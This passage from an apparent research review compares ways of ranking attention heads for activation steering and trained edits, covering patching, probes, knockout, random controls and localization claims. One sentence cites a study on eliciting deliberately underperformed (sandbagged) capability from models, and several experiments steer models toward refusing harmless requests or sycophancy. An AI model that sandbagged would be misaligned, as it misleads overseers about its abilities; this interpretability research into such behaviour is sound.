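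The order of the symbols had a large effect on the selection:

| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Shuffled | 6 to 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Random sets with the same number of heads per layer had removal scores of at most 0.07. Three runs with differently shuffled prompts chose eight, seven and six heads, and five heads were common to all three. The lowest Jaccard index between two runs was 5/9. The other orders produce the same prompts with every seed, so their perfect agreement does not measure the effect of sampling.

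Overlap between two sets of heads poorly predicted whether patching them had similar effects. The single head chosen for prompts with all the Bs first is not among the 12 chosen for prompts with all the Cs first, yet patching those 12 on the Bs-first prompts gives a recovery of 0.96. The three heads chosen for alternating prompts include that single head, but patching them on the Bs-first prompts gives −0.47. Differences in set size complicate the comparison, but recovery still ranged from −0.84 to +0.89 when every set had eight heads.

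Token position mattered even more. All the results above come from editing heads at the last token of the prompt. Editing the same heads at the symbols instead gave removal scores between 0.001 and 0.059. A head's score therefore depends on the position edited, which can be a problem for steering methods that choose heads at the last token of a prompt and then edit every token the model generates.

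To test the output metric, Li, Khargonekar and Shen repeated the search with other pairs of answer words. They compared the newly selected heads with those selected for "various" and "successful".

| Answer words | Jaccard index with the original heads | Removal / recovery, original heads | Removal / recovery, new heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.85 |
| A / B | 0.39 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
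| cat / dog | 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.64 / 0.70 |

Here, the less the two selections overlap, the more is lost by keeping the original heads. In a wider test with 256 random word pairs, the original heads passed the thresholds for removal (0.85) and recovery (0.70) in only 6% of cases.

The weight given to each score also changed the selection. The set of heads chosen by removal alone had a Jaccard index of 0.58 with the set chosen by the balanced score, and the set chosen by recovery alone had an index of 0.65. The removal-only set had a removal score of 0.89 but a recovery score of 0.65, so ranking by removal alone can miss heads that are useful for patching.

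The test of replacement values used the same heads with eight combinations of knockout and patching rules. Depending on the order of the symbols, the lowest removal score ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, and the lowest recovery score from 0.57 to 0.84. The selected heads had a substantial effect under every combination, but the test does not show whether another rule would have selected different heads.

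### When a change of heads matters

Overlap alone can't show whether instability is harmful. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a stable circuit should have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The heads in AttentionSwitch would fall short of that, with an index of 0.583 across seeds, although the defence worked equally well each time. In one of Méloux and colleagues' comparisons, six versions of a method produced circuits that reproduced the model's answers about equally well. Yet their Jaccard index with a reference circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1, partly because the circuits differed in size.

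Fixed-vector steering allows a more direct comparison of two head selections. The edits within a layer add up to one vector, so selections with different heads can produce nearly the same edit. Comparing these sums layer by layer takes no model runs. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for vectors built from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. When the contrastive examples were resampled, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and the steering vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. For sycophancy, the figures were 0.58 and 0.97. The reduction in each behaviour was also stable, at 0.175 ± 0.011 for toxicity and 0.073 ± 0.003 for sycophancy. The ± values are rough because there were only two resamples.

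Unstable selection can also be a sign that the model has no heads of the kind being sought. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for heads that make image models respond to written words in a picture. In one CLIP model, the rankings from three training seeds had Spearman correlations of at least 0.989. In InternVL's image encoder, the Jaccard index between two runs fell to 0.25 in the deepest selected layer, and editing the selected heads had no effect.

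### Checks to run before relying on a ranking

Resampling the data is the check that takes the least compute. Activations and per-example patching effects can be stored, so the scores can be recomputed 100 times without running the model again. The resampling should draw whole questions and come after the split into training and validation data. Otherwise, copies of one question can end up in both sets and inflate the probe's accuracy.

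Counting how often each head reaches the top K is more useful than a single overlap figure because it separates the heads that consistently rank highly from those near the cut-off. One can then edit only the heads that appear in, say, 80% of the resamples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a related rule for an image classifier, leaving out components whose inclusion is uncertain. Its selections overlapped by more than 0.95 even for the least stable image classes, but this was measured only across the method's own random masks, not on new data.

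The next step is to apply the edit with several of the resampled selections and compare the results on held-out prompts, including some with a new template. The instability is harmless if success varies little and every selection beats layer-matched random heads. If the random heads do just as well, even a stable ranking doesn't help in choosing heads.

The random control needs repeating as well. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested eight more random draws in each of its models with about a billion parameters. In OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. In Pythia 1B, a large effect from the original random set depended mostly on the draw. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever a random set's effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

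A knockout ranking is worth checking by measuring at least the top few dozen heads with both zero and average replacement. With 50 heads and 100 prompts, the second measurement takes 5,000 runs, about a twentieth of a full search over 1,024 heads. It can reveal heads that rank highly only because of their constant output, but not heads that the first ranking missed.

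## Which rankings predict successful steering with a fixed vector

A ranking can be reproducible and still put heads at the top where steering has little effect. The only way to find out whether a ranking predicts successful steering is to steer at its top-ranked heads and compare the results with those from other selections of heads.

### A fair test of a selection criterion

The test needs separate data for computing the scores and steering vectors, for choosing K and the strength α, and for measuring the results. Each criterion ranks the heads, and the experimenter edits the top K. The rule for the vector is the same for every criterion, so a head that two criteria both select gets the same edit under both. The experimenter also tries the same values of K and α for every criterion.

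If the edit adds the raw difference in means, a criterion that favours heads with large differences makes larger edits than other criteria at the same α. Plotting success against side effects, such as lost accuracy on a knowledge test, helps because a criterion that does better only through larger edits should also do more damage. Tallini and colleagues use a simpler rule, picking the most effective strength among those that at most double perplexity on ordinary text and keep at least 99% of the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test.

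The test also needs controls that use random heads, some drawn from the whole model and others matched by layer. Each comparison below fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Five selection rules in Generative Causal Mediation

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran by far the largest of these comparisons to test their method, Generative Causal Mediation. They used Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B-DPO and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct on three tasks: making the model refuse harmless requests, criticise a haiku that the user claims to love, and answer in verse. Each task has 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as instructions to plant a bomb or a flower. The two responses in the log-probability margin are the model's own replies, each about 128 tokens long.

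They ranked heads by activation patching, attribution patching, knockout with zeros and probe accuracy, and also selected some at random. They then edited the chosen heads in three ways. The first adds α times the difference in means. The second, called mean steering, replaces the head's output with α times its average on the contrasting prompts. The third is trained. The two untrained edits use a separate vector for each token position in the prompt, so they change how the model processes the prompt.

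K took 12 values (each whole percentage of the heads from 1% to 10%, then 50% and 100%), and α took every whole number from 1 to 10. This gave 120 settings for each combination of model, task, edit and selection rule, or 16,200 in total. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the replies, and a reply counted as a success only if it got top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency.

The table gives the average success rate over all 120 settings and all three models.

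| Edit and task | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockout | Probe accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, refusal | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Difference in means, sycophancy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Difference in means, verse | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Difference in means, all tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
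| Mean steering, refusal | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Mean steering, sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Mean steering, verse | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Mean steering, all tasks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| All three edits, all tasks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Adding the difference in means is the edit closest to ordinary fixed-vector steering. With this edit, choosing heads by exact or attribution patching worked better than choosing them by probe accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and better than choosing them at random in all nine. Attribution patching did as well as exact patching with far less computation.

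Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻⁴³ when comparing patching with probes. Their tests treat 3,240 settings as independent, although these reuse the same nine combinations and 50 prompts per task. If only the nine combinations are counted, patching would win at least eight by chance about 2% of the time. Patching's advantage is probably real, but the p-values greatly overstate the evidence for it.

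### What an average over all settings rewards

Averaging over the whole grid favors a rule that works across many settings. A rule that always succeeds in 30 of the 120 settings and never in the others averages 0.25, while one that succeeds 40% of the time in every setting averages 0.40. But anyone who tunes K and α would prefer the first rule, because they can choose a setting where it always succeeds.

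This happens in the real data too. For refusal on OLMo, knockout averaged 0.41 with the difference in means, while both kinds of patching averaged 0.55. But when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues looked for the best single setting that edits under 10% of the heads, knockout beat both, with 96% success at 9% of the heads and a strength of 10. Peak success with the difference in means was at least 94% in eight of the nine combinations. The table of best settings leaves out probes and random heads, so it doesn't show how much of patching's lead over them would remain after tuning.

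The grid also favours rules that work with few heads, because ten of the 12 values of K are 10% or less. At 100%, every rule selects the same heads, which slightly shrinks the average differences between rules. The vectors keep their natural length, so heads with large differences get larger edits, and patching may lead partly because it chooses those heads.

### Where probes win

With the difference in means, probe accuracy has the highest average in only one combination, refusal on OLMo (0.58, against 0.55 for patching). It does better with mean steering:

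- For verse on Qwen, it averages 0.45, and the next best rule 0.20.
- For verse on SOLAR, it averages 0.33, and the next best rule 0.13.
- For sycophancy on SOLAR, it averages 0.61, and the next best rule 0.46.
- For sycophancy on Qwen, it ties with both kinds of patching at 0.77.

It also wins one combination with the trained edit, again for refusal on OLMo.

It is odd that patching does clearly worse on verse, because mean steering at α = 1 is almost the same operation. Both replace the head's output with a value from the contrasting prompts. At α = 10, however, mean steering inserts ten times that value, and a patching score doesn't measure the effect of values so far outside the normal range.

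The comparison may also understate how well probes can rank heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues train the probes on head outputs at the last token of the reply, but apply the steering to the prompt. If each of the 50 pairs gives two examples, measuring probe accuracy on a fifth of the data uses only 20 examples, so many heads must tie. Many of those ties may be at 100%, because telling verse from prose at the end of a reply is easy. A continuous score measured where the steering is applied might have ranked the heads better.

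### New prompts and steering every head

All the averages above come from the same 50 prompts that supplied the scores and vectors. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested on new datasets, using 100 prompts with each of three random seeds. The success rate was 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for sycophancy, depending on the model. Sycophancy had been the easiest task on the original prompts, where steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time. The vector probably captured the difference between "love" and "hate" in a request about a haiku, which is a narrow version of sycophancy.

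The tests on these new prompts used only the best causal ranking for each model and task, so they don't show whether choosing heads by patching still works better than choosing them by probes or at random.

Steering every head at a strength of 1 often worked about as well as steering a selected few at a higher strength, on both the original and the new prompts. Steering every head at this strength sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant, but it lowered MMLU scores only a little. Steering the smallest sets of heads chosen by causal rankings tended to lower those scores the most. These results undercut the usual reason for editing only a few heads, at least for this edit.

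In inference-time intervention, by contrast, editing every head of LLaMA-7B worked worse than editing 48. Vector length may explain the difference. A raw difference in means tends to be small at a head that doesn't respond to the contrast, so adding it does little. Inference-time intervention shifts every head by a standard amount, including the uninformative heads that *IDEEA* excludes. Choosing heads carefully therefore matters more when the shift has a standard size.

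### Why knockout looks bad here and good on code

Knockout's performance depends heavily on the edit. With the difference in means, it beats random heads in all nine combinations and probe accuracy in six. With mean steering, it scores well below random heads, at 0.16 against 0.27. Its overall average of 0.26 suggests that it is no better than chance. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call it worse than random heads, but their test only failed to show that it was better.

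The sign of the score may explain this. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues select heads whose removal makes the target reply more likely, so the current output of these heads makes that reply less likely. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 5 on the original prompts and 4 on the contrasting ones, and each unit lowers the margin by 1. Removing the head raises the margin by 5, so it ranks high.

Adding α times the difference, 4 − 5 = −1, raises the margin by α. Mean steering instead sets the output to 4α and changes the margin by

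5 − 4α

This is a gain of 1 at α = 1, but a loss of 3 at α = 2 and of 35 at α = 10. Mean steering amplifies the output that made the head an obstacle. Activation patching is less likely to select this head, because the head would score only 1.

Yan and Yao found that knockout-selected heads reduced vulnerabilities in code more than probe-selected heads did. Their procedure differs in several ways.

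| | Generative Causal Mediation | Code vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Heads scored by knockout | All | The 256 with the most accurate probes |
| Unedited margin subtracted | Not in the printed formula | Yes |
| Log-probability of a response | Summed over its tokens | Divided by its length |
| Heads counted as "top" | Those whose removal most favours the target | Main text doesn't give the sign |
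| Vector | Raw difference in means | Difference divided by each entry's standard deviation |

Omitting the baseline would affect the ranking only if heads were ranked by the absolute value of the margin after the edit. For example, if the unedited margin were −12, a head that lowers it to −15 would rank above one that raises it to −5.

The sign could matter more. Yan and Yao call a head safe-promoting if removing it weakens the preference for safe code. If their top heads are the most safe-promoting ones, they come from the opposite end of the ranking from those in Generative Causal Mediation. Neither end is obviously right for steering, because a head's current contribution doesn't determine how the margin responds to an added vector.

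The pool of candidate heads probably matters too. Yan and Yao considered only heads that had already passed a filter for readability, so each head's difference in means was less likely to be noise. Their result supports using knockout as a second step after probing, not on its own.

Most of the conflict disappears when the two studies are compared on similar measures, because neither shows a large difference between the knockout and probe rankings once output quality counts. Generative Causal Mediation requires a successful reply to be relevant and fluent as well as show the target behaviour. On that measure, knockout leads probes by 0.41 to 0.37 with the difference in means. The nearest equivalent for code is the joint score for safety and correctness, on which knockout and probes tied at 42.2.

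### Scores based on the output direction

Tallini and colleagues found that their vocabulary-based ranking gave better results than probe accuracy in most cases at the same K. Steering at probe-selected heads sometimes raised the toxicity rate instead of lowering it, from 0.241 to 0.332 in DeepSeek-7B and from 0.132 to 0.145 in Llama-8B. Their explanation is that many heads can detect toxic language but only a few write it strongly into the residual stream.

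Even without their restriction on the vector, steering at their chosen heads gave higher perplexity than steering at probe-selected heads in all nine combinations of model and task. They used the probe method's published range of strengths but rescaled their own edit to match the total size of an edit to every layer. Some of their advantage therefore likely comes from steering harder. They also did not test random heads.

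The same experiment tested the ranking from Izawa and colleagues, which selects the heads in one layer that best match that layer's overall difference. In all three models, steering these heads reduced toxicity more than steering probe-selected heads did, but it changed the sentiment of film reviews less. Confining the edit to one layer may have made it too weak for the sentiment task.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* steers half of a model's heads, selected by direct logit attribution, to resolve conflicts between instructions. As controls, it also steers a random half and the unselected half. The random half did much worse than the selected half in every setting and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. The unselected half did worse still, and in some settings it was worse than not steering. A random half contains about half of the selected heads, so we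 would expect this order if the attribution score separates helpful heads from harmful ones. Selecting heads by gradient times activation worked about as well as direct logit attribution.

Two smaller tests against random heads gave different results. Heads chosen by the COMPASS score of Dutta and colleagues outperformed random heads. Heads chosen by activation separation in *ChainSearch* (2026) did not, but steering failed in that test with every selection of heads.

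### Random heads in vision-language models

Patching can find heads that matter a great deal and still leave a fixed vector with nothing useful to do. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, worked with models that answer questions about images, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a table. Their contrastive pairs show the same two objects with their positions swapped. They patched one head at a time and scored it by how much of the original answer the patch restored:

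recovery = (patched margin − swapped margin) / (original margin − swapped margin)

K was chosen by replacing the top heads' outputs with averages, one more head at a time, until the model had lost at least 90% of its preference for the right answer. The median number of heads needed was 1 in Gemma3-4B, 7 in Ministral3-3B and 12 in InternVL3.5-4B. When heads were replaced in random order, it took 91, 208 and 576 heads, respectively.

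They then steered in two ways. One adds a fixed vector. The other, which they call projective steering, amplifies whatever the head is already doing:

z ← z + α⟨z − μ, v⟩v

Here μ is the head's average output and v is a unit vector pointing from one answer to the opposite one, for example from right to left. With α = 2.75, the edit makes the head's deviation from μ 3.75 times as large along v. If the head's output for an image deviates from μ towards "left", the edit moves it further in that direction.

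The table shows the change in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, in percentage points.

| Model | Heads edited | Projective steering, patched heads | Projective steering, random heads | Fixed vector, patched heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1 | +7.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Ministral3-3B | 7 | +6.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 12 | +2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The random results are averages over five draws of heads from all layers of the language model. The heads chosen by patching are mostly in its middle and late layers, so part of their advantage could come from depth. Still, steering random heads gave almost no improvement, and patching clearly found better heads for this edit. Steering the heads chosen by patching also lowered accuracy on general image questions by up to 3.3 points.

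The fixed vector failed at the same heads. Stöhr and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 8 and found none that worked across models and datasets. Even when they tuned the strength for individual datasets, the best gain they report is 3.1 points of accuracy. The right answer is "left" for half of the images and "right" for the others, so adding the same vector every time cannot help with both. Choosing better heads would not fix this, because no single direction corresponds to answering correctly.

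They also steered only the top-ranked head from each of the two larger sets. This raised accuracy by 4.2 points in Ministral and 0.1 in InternVL, compared with 7.9 for Gemma's one selected head. Models with higher top recovery scores gained more, with scores of 1.0 in Gemma, 0.32 in Ministral and 0.26 in InternVL. But three heads from three models are weak evidence, especially as InternVL already answered 96.5% correctly and had little room to improve.

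None of these studies measures how well the scores of a model's heads correlate with the effects of steering each head alone. PASTA comes closest because it tries steering single heads, but it doesn't check whether a score that takes less compute would have predicted the results.

### Classifier importance and zeroing heads

A classifier trained on all the heads together can also rank them. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a ranking predicts the effect of removing heads. They used StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters (720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads respectively) to fill gaps in Java code.

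They treated each head's attention weights as an image, compressed the images with a vision model and sorted each head's patterns into clusters. A decision-tree classifier then predicted from the cluster labels whether the language model's completion was correct. Its accuracy was between 55% and 70%, depending on the task. A head's importance is its SHAP value, which measures how far the head's pattern moved the classifier's prediction towards "correct" or "incorrect".

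Katzy and colleagues set the outputs of 1 to 800 heads to zero, choosing those with the highest values, the lowest values or values near zero, or choosing at random. They tested each set on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Zeroing a few heads with the highest or lowest values corrected more completions than it spoiled. The largest net gain was 271 of the 2,000 completions, for predicting the end of a line with the 15-billion-parameter model. Zeroing more of these heads made performance collapse. For string literals in the smallest model, this happened at 200 heads with the highest values or 100 with the lowest. Performance declined more gradually with random heads or heads with values near zero.

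Classifier importance therefore identified heads with unusual influence, which is evidence that readable information is related to control. But the sign of a head's importance didn't predict whether removing it would help, since removing heads associated with correct answers could also improve accuracy. A score like this could help shortlist heads, but it couldn't be used to choose the steering direction.

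The gains depend on testing equal numbers of right and wrong completions. If zeroing some heads corrects 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 13% of the right ones, the net gain on 1,000 of each is 270 correct answers. But if the model is normally right 80% of the time, the same edit lowers its accuracy by 2.4 points. Katzy and colleagues also report the best result over many set sizes without choosing the size on separate data, and their random heads were not matched by layer to the selected ones.

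### Choosing a criterion for a planned edit

Attribution patching is the best-supported starting point for ranking heads when the steering vector is a raw difference in means. It takes less computation than exact patching, and the computation saved can be used for trial steering. Adding the planned vector at each of the top 50 heads, one at a time, on 50 new prompts takes 2,500 runs per steering strength and tests the actual edit at a realistic size.

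If the edit scales every vector to a set number of standard deviations, the gradient score should use that scaled vector, and it makes sense to drop heads whose difference in means changes direction across resamples of the data. No experiment above tests this combination directly. Mean steering is harder to predict at high strengths, and a signed knockout score is a poor choice for it.

The available data can limit which rankings an experimenter can use. Patching and attribution need two responses whose probabilities can be compared on the same prompt. For a behaviour spread over a long reply, the model can write both responses itself, as in Generative Causal Mediation. If the experimenter has only labelled texts, probes with a continuous score may be the practical choice. If the behaviour has a characteristic vocabulary, the experimenter can also score heads using the unembedding matrix,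 which needs no gradients, but should then check that the output is fluent.

Steering every head at a strength of 1, and a few layer-matched random sets at the planned K, is worth trying before putting much effort into any ranking, because these runs need no head scores. If they already change the behaviour with acceptable side effects, choosing heads more carefully will add little.

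## Whether the choice of heads matters when the edit is trained

Fixed-vector steering uses a vector computed from recorded activations, so a head where that vector is mostly noise is a poor choice. When the edit is trained, the optimiser fits the vector to whichever head is chosen. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) measured the effect of this difference by making both kinds of edit at the same heads.

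### Fixed vectors at probe-selected and random heads

They repeated inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They steered the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate on TruthfulQA, then 16 random sets of 16 heads, using each head's own difference in means. The probe-selected heads scored much better than the random sets on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

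This is weaker support for the ranking than it seems, because both the ranking and the vectors are computed from the same activations. A head with a weak probe also tends to have a noisy difference in means. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability margin with respect to a head's 128 output entries. The dot product of g with a random unit vector typically has a size of about ‖g‖/√128, or 9% of ‖g‖, and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the vector is as likely to lower the margin as to raise it. Training can align the vector with g, which increases the dot product to ‖g‖. A head that seems useless with a noisy fixed vector may therefore work well with a trained one.

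### Confining a trained update to chosen heads

Wang and Veitch wanted the best edit that each set of heads allows. They paired true and false answers to the same question and trained with IPO, a method for fitting a model to preferences. If ΔM is the amount by which the edit raises the margin between the true and the false answer, the loss for one pair is

(ΔM − 1/(2τ))²

They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which set targets for ΔM between 5 and 1. Going past the target also raises the loss, which discourages larger changes than necessary. (The printed formula asks for a maximum, but training has to minimise this quantity.)

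The edit itself starts from LoRA with rank one, which adds a product of two vectors, baᵀ, to a layer's output matrix W_O. If o is the stacked output of all the heads in the layer, this update adds

⟨a, o⟩ b

to the residual stream. The vector b has one entry per dimension of the stream, and each of those dimensions mixes contributions from all the heads, so no part of b belongs to a particular head. Wang and Veitch solve this by writing b as W_O c. Since W_O divides into one block per head, the addition becomes

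⟨a, o⟩ Σₕ W_O^h cₕ

Setting cₕ to zero at every unselected head confines the edit to the selected ones, each of which now receives

z ← z + ⟨a, o⟩ cₕ

This has the same form as steering, with cₕ as the vector and ⟨a, o⟩ as the strength, except that the strength varies from token to token.

However, although the edit changes only the chosen heads, its strength depends, through the vector a, on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit at an uninformative head can therefore come from the output of an informative one. The vector also adds 4,096 trained parameters to the 128 in cₕ, so an edit at one head has 4,224, slightly more than LoFiT trains at 32 heads of Llama 2-7B.

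### Random sets and single heads

With trained edits, the 16 probe-selected heads did far better than with fixed vectors and came close to the result of training every layer. But the random sets that had failed with fixed vectors often did just as well. Wang and Veitch describe the all-layer benchmark as fine-tuning the entire model, but it is a rank-one update to W_O in all 32 layers, so these results don't show that editing a few heads can match fine-tuning all the weights.

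They then trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of the 24 worked as well as training every layer, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would each be sufficient alone, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 430.

This undermines the idea that one special head controls truthfulness, but it is weak evidence about the probe ranking. A random sample of 24 heads would contain on average only 0.4 of the top 16, so it was unlikely to include successful heads with high probe accuracy. Finding out whether more than a fifth of the top-ranked heads succeed would have required training an edit at each of them separately. The choice of head still mattered when only one was edited, because the other 19 heads in the sample fell short.

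The single-head results may explain why random sets do so well. Suppose that a set works whenever it contains at least one sufficient head. With a success rate of 5 in 24, a random set of 16 would then work with probability

1 − (19/24)¹⁶ ≈ 0.98

while a random set of three would work only about half the time. The calculation assumes that the other heads in the set do no harm, which is plausible because training can leave their vectors close to zero.

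### From a successful edit to a location

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that a behaviour is located where they made it. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. An edit at the chosen heads changes the behaviour as intended.
2. The same kind of edit at other heads does not.
3. The edits at both sets of heads are close to the best possible there.
4. If some heads can control a behaviour and others cannot, the behaviour is located at the heads that can.

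Many studies test only the first premise. In Wang and Veitch's replication with fixed vectors, the first two premises hold, but the third fails because much better edits existed at the random heads. In the experiment with trained edits, the third premise is more reasonable, but the second fails.

The fourth premise is also doubtful, because an edit can work at a head that the model doesn't normally rely on. Success shows only that editing the head can produce the intended effect.

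The same point limits Wang and Veitch's conclusion that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable. Trained edits at random heads show that many places can control truthfulness, but the unedited model might still compute it in only a few. Knockouts would test that better. Wang and Veitch have better support for their claim that watching a small set of heads would not be a safe way to track truthfulness, since a change elsewhere can alter the model's answers.

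### The earlier case of factual edits

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap for edits that replace one fact with another. They studied MLP layers, not attention heads, in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", then restores the clean activations at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns:

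tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p clean − p noised)

ROME, a popular editing method, uses averaged tracing results to choose which layer's weights to change. Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing effect at a layer predicts how well ROME edits the same fact at that layer. Across 652 facts, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's default layer and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

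ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for any score to predict. The other editing methods are more informative. Across all the methods and versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. One of the largest gains, still only about 3 points, came from "fact forcing". In this task, which closely matches what tracing measures, training makes the model give the right answer despite a noised subject.

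A ranking of sites can fail in two ways. Sometimes nearly every site works, as with ROME or Wang and Veitch's sets of 16 heads, so random sites are good enough. In other cases the sites differ a lot but the score doesn't track the difference, as with several of the fine-tuning edits that Hase and colleagues studied, so one needs a better score or a direct search.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up in other layers. Tracing shows where a fact normally passes through the network, but it doesn't show where to change that fact.

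Later work on unlearning, which trains a model to forget something, has extended and qualified this result. Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran controlled tests of updates restricted to selected parameters in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), those tests showed no causal link between successful forgetting and targeting the parameters that a localisation method picks.

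Such tests have no independent record of where the knowledge is stored, so Boglioni and colleagues created one. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details for six groups of people. Training on each group's details could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then used unlearning methods to remove three groups' details and measured whether the methods had changed the weights assigned to those groups. The score is 0.5 for an indiscriminate change and 1 for perfect targeting.

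SimNPO, a leading unlearning method, made the smaller model forget email addresses almost as well as a method given the location of the right weights, but its targeting score was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. After further training on other people's details, the model edited with the informed method leaked the fewest forgotten addresses. Editing the right place may therefore make forgetting more durable even when it hardly changes the immediate result. But the two methods were equally resistant to this leakage for phone and licence numbers, and the main comparison doesn't include the informed method's simple training objective on random weights. The experiment also deliberately confined the details to known weights, and ordinary knowledge may be more spread out.

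### Trained edits that still benefit from selection

In LoFiT, heads chosen by learned scaling beat random heads by four points on average, even though the offsets were trained separately for each set of heads. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also reports that selected heads beat random ones under a learned edit, in models with 24 and 32 billion parameters.

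Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested a trained edit alongside their two untrained ones. It uses ReFT, or representation fine-tuning, which learns to replace a head's output along a few directions:

z ← z + Rᵀ(Wz + b − Rz)

The rows of R are the directions, Rz gives the current values along them, and Wz + b gives the new values. The edit is trained to make the model give the contrasting reply to the original prompt.

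For each edit, they compared their causal rankings with probes and with random heads on nine combinations of model and task, which gave 18 comparisons per edit. At least one causal ranking was significantly better in 94% of the comparisons with difference-in-means steering, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT. The ReFT figure comes from five of the nine comparisons with random heads and three of the nine with probes. Two of the other ten ReFT comparisons are uninformative, because ReFT almost never produced verse in SOLAR, whichever heads they edited.

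The average success rates show that the remaining advantage over random heads comes mostly from one model:

| ReFT, average over three tasks | Activation patching | Probe accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| OLMo | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| SOLAR | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| All three | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

With ReFT, patching's lead over random heads is 0.08, compared with 0.20 with the difference in means. Knockout has the lowest average with ReFT (0.21), but it had the best single setting among the causal rankings in four of the nine combinations. The order of the rankings therefore seems to matter less once someone tunes the number of heads and the strength.

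This is a weaker test of trained edits than Wang and Veitch's. One passage in the paper describes extracting a steering vector from the trained ReFT weights. The researchers scaled this vector to length one, then applied it at strengths from 1 to 10. If they discarded the rest of the trained edit, they were no longer using the best edit that training had found at each head.

### Data, number of heads, capacity and metric

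The three main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Wang and Veitch | LoFiT | ReFT in Generative Causal Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6,560 answer pairs from about 490 questions | 134 to 326 examples per task | 50 prompts per task |
| Heads edited | 16, or 1 | 16 to 48 | 1% to 100% |
| Trained edit | Vector whose strength depends on the whole layer | Constant vector | Vector rescaled after training |
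| Measure | Judged free answers | Multiple choice or exact match | Judged free replies, averaged over settings |
| Selected against random heads | Often equal with 16 heads | Four points better | 0.08 better than random with patching |

The metric explains at least part of the disagreement. When the edits were trained, Wang and Veitch's probe-selected heads still had a small advantage over random heads on multiple-choice scores. LoFiT's result on TruthfulQA is also based on multiple-choice scores. These scores compare prepared answers, so they can improve without any change in what the model writes.

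Yin and colleagues tested free-form answers to TruthfulQA, but not with random heads. On Llama 2-7B, truthfulness multiplied by informativeness was 58.9% with LoFiT, 56.6% with LoRA and 60.8% with RED, which trains scalings and offsets without selecting heads. Selecting heads had no clear advantage over editing more of the model on this measure. However, the metric can't fully explain whether the choice of heads matters, since random heads did badly on free-form answers in Qwen with ReFT.

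The edits' different capacities may explain more of it. Wang and Veitch's edit can grow or shrink with the layer's activity, while LoFiT's constant vector has to suit every prompt and can't compensate in this way at an unsuitable head. Wang and Veitch mention using a constant strength but chose the more flexible version because they wanted the best possible edit. Running both versions at the same random heads would show how much the flexibility matters.

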